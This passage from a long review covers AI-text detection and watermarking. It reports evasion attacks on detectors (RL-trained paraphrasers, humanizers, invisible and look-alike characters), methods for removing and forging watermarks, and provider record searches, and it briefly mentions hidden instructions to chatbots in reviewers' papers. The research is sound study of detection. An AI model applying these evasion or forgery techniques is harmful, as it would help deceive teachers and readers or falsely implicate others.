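| StealthRL | 2.4% | 2.51 | 2.64 |

MAGE's detector did best against StealthRL, catching 8.9% of the paraphrased text, while the other three caught 0.2% each. But this panel was easier to beat than it sounds, because Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two mid-sized GPT-2 models instead of the stronger Falcon models its creators used. With the GPT-2 models, it caught only 37% of even the unaltered text. They did not test any commercial detectors.

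StealthRL also distorted the texts. Another model scored whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other, and the average fell from 0.97 for plain paraphrases to 0.32 for StealthRL. So much of StealthRL's advantage over the milder attacks may come from changing what the text said. Ranganath and Ramesh describe it as a stress test for detectors, not as a paraphraser of equal quality.

In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between evading detection and preserving meaning. They trained one rewriting model solely to evade MAGE's detector and another to evade it while staying above a minimum similarity to the original. At its usual threshold, the detector missed 0.7% of unaltered machine texts, 3% of plain paraphrases, 89.5% of texts from the first model and 72.5% of texts from the second.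 By this measure, preserving meaning makes evasion only modestly less effective.

The measure may be too lenient, though. Wang and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context, and required an average of at least 0.85. In Ranganath and Ramesh's test, StealthRL's rewrites averaged 0.87 on BERTScore, although they often changed the meaning of the originals. The two teams may have computed the score differently, since plain paraphrases averaged 0.93 in one paper and 0.85 in the other. Human readers would be a better check than either team's automatic measures.

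### Detectors trained on humanized text

Students are more likely to pay for a humanizer than to train a rewriting model. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a paper by researchers at Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found large differences in quality. The best kept the tone and vocabulary of the original, while the worst inserted invented citations, strings of question marks and nonsensical sentences. When GPT-4o had to choose the more fluent version, it chose the humanized text 26% of the time for the best tools and under 3% of the time for the worst.

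The company then trained a detector on text from the better tools. Its engineers humanized both human and machine documents and kept the original labels, so a humanized student essay still counted as human. They did this so the detector would learn to ignore the humanizer's effects. Humanized text made up only 0.68% of the training set, though the engineers repeated it many times.

The table shows results on student essays, many by English learners. The first two columns use a threshold that flags 5% of human essays, and the last two use each detector's normal threshold.

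| Detector | Machine text caught | Humanized text caught | Humanized text caught, normal threshold | Human essays flagged, normal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Pangram's model, no humanized training text | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's model, with humanized training text | 100% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

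Under the fixed 5% limit, the extra training added less than three percentage points. Most of the detector's strength came from the company's usual training method. The last two columns show larger gains partly because the new detector flagged more text of every kind at its normal threshold, not just humanized text. It would have wrongly flagged about 34 of every 1,000 students who wrote their own essays, up from about 3. When the engineers also added text from the low-quality humanizers, the false positive rate rose to 6%.

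Masrour and colleagues also attacked their own detector by fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate the humanized texts that had evaded it. The detector still caught 93.2% of GPT-4o's rewrites. This was a company's test of its own product, but Jabarian and Imas's outside comparison also found that Pangram missed few of the texts that StealthGPT had rewritten. Training on humanized text therefore seems to work against tools that a company can buy and study. A custom attack is harder to prepare for. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, an agent cut Pangram's detection rate to 27%.

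### Altering human text as well

Nearly all of these experiments compare altered machine text with untouched human text. But people's writing also passes through grammar checkers, translation tools and web pages that add formatting characters. Shill and Nandi therefore made the same changes to both kinds of text. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean human documents, then counted how many altered human documents it flagged.

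The worst results came from zero-width characters, which are invisible to readers. After the researchers inserted them into the human documents in RAID, a simple log-likelihood test flagged 98% of the documents as AI-generated, and Binoculars flagged 62%. On a second collection, DetectRL, the log-likelihood test flagged all 1,440 human documents. The repeated invisible character probably becomes easy for a language model to predict within a few words, which makes the whole text seem highly predictable.

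The usual comparison alters only the machine text, and by that measure the invisible characters appeared to improve detection. They raised the log-likelihood test's AUROC from 0.75 on clean text to almost 1.00. When the human text contained them too, the AUROC was 0.58. Across the two collections, 39 combinations of detector and alteration showed a higher AUROC when only the machine text was altered, and none showed a statistically significant gain when both kinds of text were.

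DIPPER also caused false alarms, though fewer. After DIPPER reworded human documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Whether these count as errors is debatable, since a machine chose the final wording.

Simple character edits also hid machine text from some detectors better than paraphrasing did. Inserting zero-width characters reduced the catch rate of a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers from 23% to zero, while paraphrasing with DIPPER reduced it to 19%. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets reduced Binoculars' catch rate from 74% to 16%.

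However, these edits are easy to undo. Shill and Nandi wrote a short cleaning step that removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and collapses extra spaces. It brought the log-likelihood test's false positive rate back from 98% to 1% and restored most of the lost detection. The experiment inserted so many invisible characters that the altered documents shared no three-character sequences with the originals, which ordinary copying and pasting would rarely do. The 98% rate is a good reason to clean texts before scoring them, but it is not an estimate of how many honest writers are falsely accused.

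Synonyms are a more lasting problem because no cleaning step can recover the original words. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced the catch rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%. The two trained classifiers lost much less, and synonyms almost never caused false alarms. Shill and Nandi tested only open detectors, and used only English texts from 2024 or earlier.

### The total variation bound

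These attacks defeat particular detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues also asked whether any detector could succeed, including one that nobody has built yet. Their answer uses the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose people produce each possible text x with probability H(x), and a machine produces it with probability M(x). Then

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

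where the sum covers all possible texts. If only three texts existed, and people wrote them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time while the machine wrote them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, the TV would be ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

A detector has to choose some set of texts to flag. Its true positive rate is the machine's total probability for that set, and its false positive rate is the human total. The TV is the largest difference that any set can produce, so for every detector

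TPR ≤ FPR + TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound on the AUROC follows from a picture. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a triangle in the upper left corner whose two short sides have length 1 − TV. The area of that triangle is (1 − TV)²/2, which leaves

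AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. For a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an equivalent limit on errors. If human and machine texts are equally common, even the best possible detector is wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, because some texts could have come from either source and don't contain the information needed to tell which.

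The theorem is not in dispute, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that better language models have a smaller TV distance from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues state this assumption openly, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure the distance precisely for real text because there are too many possible texts. Part of their evidence came from the samples that OpenAI published during GPT-2's staged release. The estimated distance between those samples and human web pages shrank as the model grew. In a second experiment, they used an artificial language simple enough to calculate the distance exactly, and larger networks also came closer to the source they were imitating.

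Both experiments used models trained only to imitate a source. For such models, the assumption roughly describes what training does. But post-training doesn't particularly push a chat assistant to write like a random person, so the assistant can become more capable without its writing becoming more human.

Krishna and colleagues separately objected that the bound does not apply when a provider searches its own records of past outputs, because those records contain information that the text lacks.

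### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but argued that it rarely settles the matter, because a detector often has more than one text to go on. A social media account may have hundreds of posts. If all n posts come from the same source and are independent of one another, then the TV between whole collections of posts is

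TV_n = 1 − exp(−n·I + smaller terms)

where I is the Chernoff information, a measure of how well a single post distinguishes the two sources. Unless the sources are identical, I is greater than zero and TV_n approaches 1 as the posts accumulate.

Suppose 55% of machine posts contain some feature, such as a closing question, and 45% of human posts do. The TV for a single post is 0.1, and guessing from one post is right 55% of the time. A detector that checks whether most of an account's posts have the feature is right about 84% of the time with 101 posts and about 98% of the time with 401. Chakraborty and colleagues find that reaching an AUROC of ε takes on the order of (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)) texts, so halving the TV quadruples the number needed.

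The experiments supported the trend. On news and Wikipedia-style passages, the AUROC of OpenAI's 2019 detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing without guidance from a detector reduced the large detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. Giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, though the extra evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text of the same quality would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81.

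The proof depends on independence, and real posts by one author are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the result to groups of related texts, such as sentences on one topic, and found that detection then requires more samples but remains possible. The extension still assumes that every text comes from one of two fixed sources, "human" or "machine", and a particular person matches neither. If a woman ends 55% of her own posts with a question, the detector in the example will classify her as a machine about 98% of the time after 401 posts. More text increases the detector's confidence in whichever description fits the account better, even if neither fits the person and the answer is wrong. The proof also does not cover someone who writes half of the posts and generates the rest.

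Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one covers what happens as the distributions of human and machine writing move closer together and the other covers how much evidence a detector needs to exploit the remaining difference. He adds that a longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but brings its error close to zero only under further assumptions about how the two kinds of writing differ.

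### How far apart human and machine writing are now

The inequality also means that the TV is at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, for the kinds of text in the test. In Jabarian and Imas's comparison, Pangram caught at least 99.7% of each generator's text while flagging at most 1% of human passages. The TV between those human and machine passages was therefore at least about 0.987, apart from sampling error. *Hitting a Moving Target* states the same limit in terms of accuracy, which cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2 when human and machine texts count equally. It reports accuracy of over 99% for detectors with well-matched training data, which implies a TV of at least 0.98.

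At a total variation (TV) distance of 0.98, the bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.9998. So for unaltered text from chat assistants, Sadasivan and colleagues' limit is correct but barely restricts detectors, and Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is hardly needed. When a detector does badly on such text, as Binoculars did on GPT-4o's academic writing, the cause is usually a weakness in the detector rather than the theoretical limit.

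Rewriting could in principle reduce the TV, but the attacks described here seem mostly to have made machine text differ from human text in ways that existing detectors miss. The scientific abstracts that evaded Pangram in *Hitting a Moving Target* were still almost perfectly separable from human abstracts for a detector trained on suitable examples. StealthRL is an even clearer case. After the attack, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.055 and 0.089, far below the 0.5 of a random guess, although Ranganath and Ramesh describe both as close to chance. Binoculars rated the rewritten text as more human than real human text about 95% of the time, because the attack had made it much less predictable than human writing. A defender who reversed the test would have had an AUROC of about 0.945, which by the bound requires a TV of at least 0.67. An attacker who expected a reversed test could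 aim to match the predictability of human writing instead. Cheng and colleagues' method came closer to doing so, producing text with nearly human perplexity.

All of these estimates apply to particular pairs of sources. Schnell points out that neither human nor machine writing has a single distribution. A child taking an exam, for example, writes differently from a scientist working in a second language. A general-purpose detector has to handle the closest pair, and a TV of 0.98 for one pair is little evidence about the others. A novelist and a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on that novelist's complete works may be a close pair, since Pangram rarely flagged such text. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may write in a way that Pangram has not learned to recognize. Testing which explanation is right would require a detector trained on that model's output.

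## Watermarks in generated text

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on whatever differences a generator happens to leave in its writing. A provider can make detection easier by watermarking the text, which means biasing the choice of words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a matching test can find. (The machine-learning conference ICML has also used "watermark" for hidden instructions, a different technique.) On unaltered texts of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, the test for a recent watermark detected over 99% of marked texts, with about one false alarm in 100,000. Watermarking also works for new models if their providers apply it. But paraphrasing removes most watermarks, and people can run open-weight models without one.

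### The green-list watermark

Most later work builds on a scheme from the University of Maryland. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, favor a different part of the vocabulary at every position in the text. To pick each token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the language model as usual, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score.
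2. It puts the preceding token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
3. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary, then puts a share γ of the tokens on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
4. It adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token.

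With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. Suppose that "harbor" is red, "port" is green and the model gives each a 50% probability. The watermark raises "port" to 88%. If the model had given "harbor" 99% and "port" 1%, "port" would rise only to about 7%, so the watermark rarely forces a bad word. A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens, which would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

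The test doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the green list at each position from the text itself and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 140 green tokens has z = 40/7.07 = 5.66, a score that fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would reach. If rewriting leaves only 115 green tokens, z falls to 15/7.07 = 2.12. About one unmarked text in 60 would score that high, so a careful tester could no longer call the text watermarked.

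Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which gives about three false alarms in 100,000. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of 200-token news passages from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. Most of the passages they missed were highly predictable, typically human writing that the model had memorized. Such text offers few choices between words, which the watermark depends on.

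Anyone who knows the hash function can run the test described so far. A provider can mix a secret key into the hash so that only someone with the key can rebuild the lists.

The false positive rate comes from a formula rather than a sample of human writing. This is an advantage over trained detectors, whose false positive rates can rise when people's writing differs from the training data. But the formula treats every token as an independent trial, which is wrong when a phrase repeats, because its tokens have the same colors each time. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, tested the calculated rates on a million unwatermarked web texts. At a nominal rate of one in 100,000, a test should flag about ten. A green-list scheme that hashes one preceding token flagged 10, and a variant that hashes four flagged 136. Their own scheme, VOW, counts each distinct combination of tokens only once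 and flagged 6. It detected 93.6% of watermarked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200.

The watermark lowers output quality. With VOW, a small Qwen model solved 50.0% of programming problems, down from 54.9%, and 78.0% of math problems, down from 81.1%. Code and calculations leave little room for choosing between words, so even a slight bias toward the watermark's favored words can produce an error.

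### Schemes that preserve the model's probabilities

A green list changes how likely each word is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, while working at OpenAI, designed a scheme with Jan Hendrik Kirchner that avoids this by controlling only the random draw. Like the green-list scheme with a key, it hashes the preceding tokens together with a secret, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains. The hash gives each candidate token i a number r_i between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the highest value of

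r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "harbor" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, and "port" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.8. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so the program writes "port".

Each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it, averaged over all possible values of r. But the winners tend to have high values of r, and someone with the key can check for this by adding up −ln(1 − r) for every token in the text. The average is 1 per token in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text. In the example, "port" contributes 1.6. The scheme preserves the quality of any single answer but makes answers less varied, because the same context always produces the same values of r. It also adds no signal where the model gives a single token a probability of 1.

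Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, for instance "harbor", "port", "dock" and "harbor" again. In each round, a keyed function gives every remaining candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The last round's winner goes into the text. Frequent candidates still win often, so the text reads normally, but the winners have higher scores than chance would give. The detector averages these scores, which come to about 0.5 in ordinary text. With two candidates per match, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average, as Aaronson's scheme does.

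Google DeepMind tested its watermark on users of the Gemini chatbot by watermarking some of nearly 20 million responses. Dathathri, See and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm a chatbot's answers, but the test did not measure how well the watermark survives editing.

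Christ, Gunn and Zamir went further with a watermark that is cryptographically undetectable. Their scheme represents each token as a string of bits and sets each bit by comparing a keyed number with the model's probability that the bit is 1. A test that uses the key can find the resulting pattern, but without the key no efficient program can distinguish the watermarked text from the model's ordinary output, even after many queries. The guarantee covers the quality of the text and the secrecy of the mark, but not the mark's survival when the text is changed.

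A publicly detectable watermark embeds a digital signature that anyone can check without the provider's key. It needs long texts, and in Luan and colleagues' comparison it degraded the output so much that the model solved none of the programming problems.

VOW lets an organization check confidential documents without showing them to the provider. The organization disguises each combination of tokens before sending it. The provider applies its key and returns the results with a proof that it used the right key. The organization then removes the disguise and counts the green tokens. The provider learns how many combinations there were but not which tokens they contained.

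A watermark can also carry a message, such as the number of the account that requested the text. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MajorMark that divides the vocabulary into groups, one for each bit of the message. It favors the groups whose bits have the message's more common value, so counting the tokens from each group reveals the message. From 500 tokens, two versions of the method recovered about 97% and 98% of the bits in a 32-bit message. But a single wrong bit points to the wrong account. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, the two versions detected the watermark and recovered the whole message in only 25.5% and 68.7% of texts. A provider can therefore often establish that its model wrote a text without being able to identify the account that requested it.

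### Light edits and translation

An edit does more damage when the hash uses more preceding tokens. Changing one token alters its own color and the lists at every later position whose hash includes it. If someone changes a share q of the tokens at random, and each list depends on the h tokens before it, about (1 − q)^(h+1) of the positions stay intact. With 30% of tokens changed, that is 49% for h = 1 and 17% for h = 4.

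*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) extends the green-list scheme to hashes of several preceding tokens. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) instead uses one fixed green list at every position, so 70% of the positions would survive the same edits. It proves that this makes the watermark twice as robust to edits as the original scheme. But a fixed list should be easier to work out, since a model that always favors the same words will overuse them in everything it writes.

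*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested the fixed-list scheme and SynthID-Text on output from 100 prompts. The table uses the paper's average detection scores to estimate how much of each watermark's signal remained after the text was changed, with untouched watermarked text as 100% and unwatermarked text as 0%.

| Change | Fixed green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words | 87% | 18% |
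| Synonyms for up to 30% of words | 67% | 15% |
| Deleting up to 10% of words | 74% | 21% |
| Translation into another language and back | 73–78% | 40–47% |
| Rewording with BART | 53% | 69% |
| Rewording with Pegasus | 16% | 60% |

The synonym results are close to the formula's predictions of 70% for a fixed list and 17% for a hash of four tokens, SynthID-Text's usual setting. Reordering words barely affects the fixed list because its count ignores word order. Deletion hurt SynthID-Text much more than the formula predicts, so hash length can't be the whole explanation.

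The results for BART and Pegasus, two older language models, are harder to interpret because both models may have shortened the texts. The version of BART in this test was trained to summarize news. Shortening a text lowers its z-score even if the share of green tokens stays the same, but it makes SynthID-Text's average noisier without lowering it. Ng and colleagues don't report the texts' lengths, so their test can't separate the effect of rewording from that of shortening.

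They also don't report detection at a fixed false positive rate, and their measure of success overstates how well the watermarks survive attacks. They counted SynthID-Text's watermark as removed only if the score fell below 0.5, which happened to at most 14% of texts under any attack. But about half of all unwatermarked texts score above 0.5, so a usable detector needs a higher threshold. If the scores of unwatermarked texts follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.522. Watermarked texts scored an average of 0.510 after synonym replacement and between 0.526 and 0.530 after translation. A detector with a threshold of 0.522 would therefore miss most of the texts with synonyms and catch more than half of the translated ones.

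In Luan and colleagues' test, green-list schemes that hash fewer tokens were more robust to synonym replacement. They still detected over 85% of sufficiently long texts, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, after a program replaced 30% of the eligible words. Misspellings weaken watermarks disproportionately because they change how a program splits words into tokens. Altering 10% of the characters lowered the share of bits MajorMark recovered correctly to about 82%, while shuffling whole sentences left it at 95% or more.

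The publicly detectable scheme was by far the most fragile in Ng and colleagues' test. Every type of change removed its watermark from every text, because the signature depends on exact tokens.

### Paraphrase and adaptive removal

Rewording a whole text weakens a watermark much more than scattered edits do, though a long enough text can partly make up for it. The rewritten text in the earlier example had 115 green tokens out of 200, or 57.5%, and a z-score of 2.12. With the same share of green tokens, an 800-token text would have 460, and z would be 60/14.14 = 4.24, enough to pass the threshold of 4. Because z grows with the square root of the length, doubling z takes four times as much text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found in 2023 that watermarks could be detected reliably after rewriting when there was enough text.

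Newer results are less encouraging. Luan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase 500 watermarked answers. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, VOW detected fewer than 10% of either model's paraphrases, regardless of text or hash length. None of the schemes they tested remained reliable. The older green-list schemes also did worse against GPT-3.5 Turbo than earlier work had reported, which suggests that detection depends heavily on the generator and the paraphrasing method.

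*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) compared several levels of effort to remove watermarks from texts of up to 512 tokens, using a detection threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts. Simple edits such as synonyms and contractions removed Aaronson's watermark less than 20% of the time. Plain paraphrases by ordinary language models removed it 62% to 86% of the time.

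They then trained paraphrasing models to remove watermarks. These adaptive attacks assume that the attacker knows how a scheme works but doesn't have its key. They succeeded on more than 96% of texts for each of four schemes, including the green-list scheme, Aaronson's, and Christ, Gunn and Zamir's. Another language model rated the rewritten texts about as good as ChatGPT's paraphrases or slightly better. A paraphraser trained against one scheme also removed the others' watermarks at least 94% of the time, so keeping the scheme secret would not help much.

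At about 500 tokens, unaltered watermarked text was far past the detection threshold. After a plain paraphrase, the typical text had a p-value of 0.10, meaning one in ten unwatermarked texts would look at least as watermarked. After adaptive removal, the typical p-value was 0.4, close to the 0.5 typical of text with no watermark. Longer texts would therefore improve detection much less after adaptive removal than after a plain paraphrase.

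The MajorMark paper tested one of these trained paraphrasers on its own method and on two older ones that embed messages. Paraphrasing reduced the share of message bits recovered correctly to between 53% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment measured only bit accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a yes-or-no test at a fixed false positive rate would still have detected a watermark. But this accuracy is too low to trace a text to an account, since even 60% leaves about 13 of 32 bits wrong.

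### Forged watermarks

A watermark can also fail if someone forges it by producing text that passes the test although the provider's model never wrote it. A forger could make a person's writing look machine-made or blame a company for abusive text.

Luan and colleagues showed that a forger doesn't need the key if the detection service reveals which tokens are green. They had a language model use that feedback to choose between candidate words, and made 1,000 texts for each of three green-list schemes, with 300 distinct combinations of tokens in each text. At a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000, the tests accepted as watermarked all of the forgeries for VOW and one older scheme, and 90% of those for the other older scheme. Forging VOW text took about 1.5 queries per token, and the result was nearly as fluent as real watermarked text.

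A watermark's low false positive rate is therefore guaranteed only for text written without the key and without feedback from the detector. A provider could look for suspicious series of queries, but VOW's privacy protection makes this harder because it hides what people are checking. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off between access and security when it published its GPT-2 detector. A service that returned only a yes or no and limited the number of queries would reveal less, but it would also be less useful for checking results.

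### Why a determined attacker can remove any watermark

The attacks so far might only mean that current schemes are poor. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that the problem is more basic. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the text, and prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

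- The attacker can judge whether a new response to a prompt is at least as good as the original one.
- The attacker can make small random changes that keep the quality up reasonably often, and a long series of such changes can lead from one good response to a wide range of others in a practical amount of time.

The attacker starts with a watermarked essay and changes a few words at random. The attacker keeps the new version if it is at least as good and otherwise goes back to the previous one. After enough steps, the essay depends very little on the original, and therefore very little on the secret key used to watermark it. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags only 1% of texts that are unrelated to its key, so it will miss the final essay about 99% of the time.

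The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme, and the models that make the changes can be much weaker than the one that wrote the essay. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on detection depends on how similar human and machine writing are, so a provider can avoid it by using a watermark to make machine writing more distinctive. But this result shows that an attacker who meets these two assumptions can remove the watermark.

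Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging an answer is usually no harder than writing one. A user could ask the watermarked model to grade each version. The second assumption fails for some prompts, such as a set of equations with one solution in a required format. But a watermark can't work for those prompts either, because watermarking also requires many good possible answers.

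The second assumption seems more doubtful for long and tightly argued texts. A small change would often break a proof or a legal contract, and reaching a different good version might require passing through bad ones that the attacker would reject. The attack also looks for another essay that would get the same grade, even if its meaning is different. That is enough for a student with a general assignment but not for a scientist who has to report particular results.

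In the experiment on news passages from Llama 2, the attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed list. An unmarked text has about a 5% chance of scoring above 1.645, so the rewritten texts typically fell below even that lenient threshold. GPT-4 preferred the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the comparison included only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

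The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. These can still help developers keep machine text out of training data, and they make cheating or spam less convenient. Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to keep shifting toward attackers, because better models are also better at judging and rewriting text. A watermark can therefore become easier to remove even if it carries over unchanged to each new generator.

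### Which providers use text watermarks

The provider has to add a watermark while its model is generating the text. Outside researchers can't add one to text that already exists, however early they get access to the model. A provider that watermarks its text also has to accept any loss of quality and risks losing customers to rivals that don't.

OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text but held it back. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when there was enough text. In a survey for the company, nearly a third of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a competitor didn't. OpenAI responded that the method was highly accurate and survived local changes, but that people could easily get around it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that a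 watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. The later experiments support OpenAI's point about rewording. But the survey suggests that commercial reasons mattered too, and a more robust watermark would have driven away the same customers.

Google, by contrast, put SynthID-Text into Gemini. Luan and colleagues cite a figure of over ten billion items that Google has marked with SynthID. That figure isn't limited to text, since Google also uses the name for its image, audio and video watermarks. People have to upload a text to Google's portal to check it, and they can't verify the result independently.

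Neither company can do much about models with open weights. The watermark is usually a few lines of code in the step that picks each token, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. OpenAI could not have enforced one on GPT-2 after it published the weights in 2019. Someone who wants unmarked text can also use an open model to reword the output of a watermarked one. So watermarks work best on text that people copy from a major chatbot with little change. Such text may be a large share of all machine text, but it leaves out the output of the propagandists and spammers OpenAI worried about in 2019.

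### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market another six months.

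Article 50 also covers open-source systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts. Their developers must therefore supply a marking method with their models, but this doesn't stop users from removing it. According to Luan and colleagues, California's narrower law requires large providers to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text.

The Act doesn't name a technique. In December 2025, the Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which treated no single technique as enough. It called for providers to combine several, including digitally signed metadata and watermarks within the content, and to give people a way to check for them. Metadata is of little use for ordinary text, because it disappears when someone copies a paragraph into an email. That leaves the watermark, which may not survive a paraphrase, and any record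 the provider has kept of what its model wrote.

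## Provider records, account monitoring and planted instructions

A company that runs a chatbot can keep a copy of every answer and search the copies for a match to a suspect text, even one that has been reworded. In a 2023 experiment, such a search found 80% to 97% of reworded texts. Account records have also helped OpenAI trace influence campaigns, and a conference hid instructions to chatbots in the papers it sent to reviewers and caught reviewers who had used them. None of these defenses needed early access to a model, and none judges a text by its style, so they don't fail just because newer models write differently. They depend on control over the service that produces a text or the document fed into it, so they miss people who work outside that control.

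### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed searching stored outputs in the same paper that introduced DIPPER, their paraphrasing model. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps most of the content, so it should still resemble its original more closely than unrelated human writing does. The provider does the following:

1. It turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content, and stores it.
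2. When someone submits a suspicious text, it turns that text into a vector y′ in the same way.
3. It compares y′ with every stored vector y_i and keeps the highest similarity: score = max_i (y′ · y_i) / (|y′| |y_i|).
4. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

An exact copy scores 1 and a paraphrase scores less. A lower threshold catches texts that have been reworded more heavily, but it also flags more people who happened to write something close to an old answer.

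The researchers also tried BM25, a standard search-engine method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. After BM25 found the best match, they scored the overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total words in both texts. If a 100-word paraphrase shares 60 words with a 110-word original, the overlap is 120/210, or 0.57.

The table shows the share of texts each method detected after DIPPER's heaviest rewording, at a 1% false positive rate. The texts were long-form answers to questions. The database held 9,000 answers from three models, all given the same questions to make the search harder.

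| Method | GPT-2 | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | – |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 32.7% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Search by meaning | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| Search by shared words (BM25) | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

BM25 probably did better than the search by meaning because even a thorough paraphrase keeps names, numbers and technical terms. Both methods found every unaltered answer.

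A real provider has far more than 9,000 answers to search, and each one is another chance for a coincidental match. If a human text has a probability q of passing the threshold against one stored output, its probability of passing against at least one of N outputs is 1 − (1 − q)^N, assuming independence. To keep this probability at 1%, q can be no higher than about 7 in 10 billion with 15 million outputs, or 5 in a trillion with 2 billion. The provider therefore has to raise the threshold as the database grows, and more paraphrases fall below it.

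Krishna and colleagues measured this effect with databases of 1 million to 15 million outputs. As the database grew, the share of paraphrases that BM25 found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. They estimated that ChatGPT received about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, so 15 million outputs was about five hours' worth. They also estimated that a month of outputs would need only 5 terabytes of storage and that a laptop could search it in 130 seconds. Storage and search time are therefore smaller worries than accuracy, which only a provider has enough data to measure at full size. A teacher could narrow the search by giving the dates between which a student probably wrote an essay.

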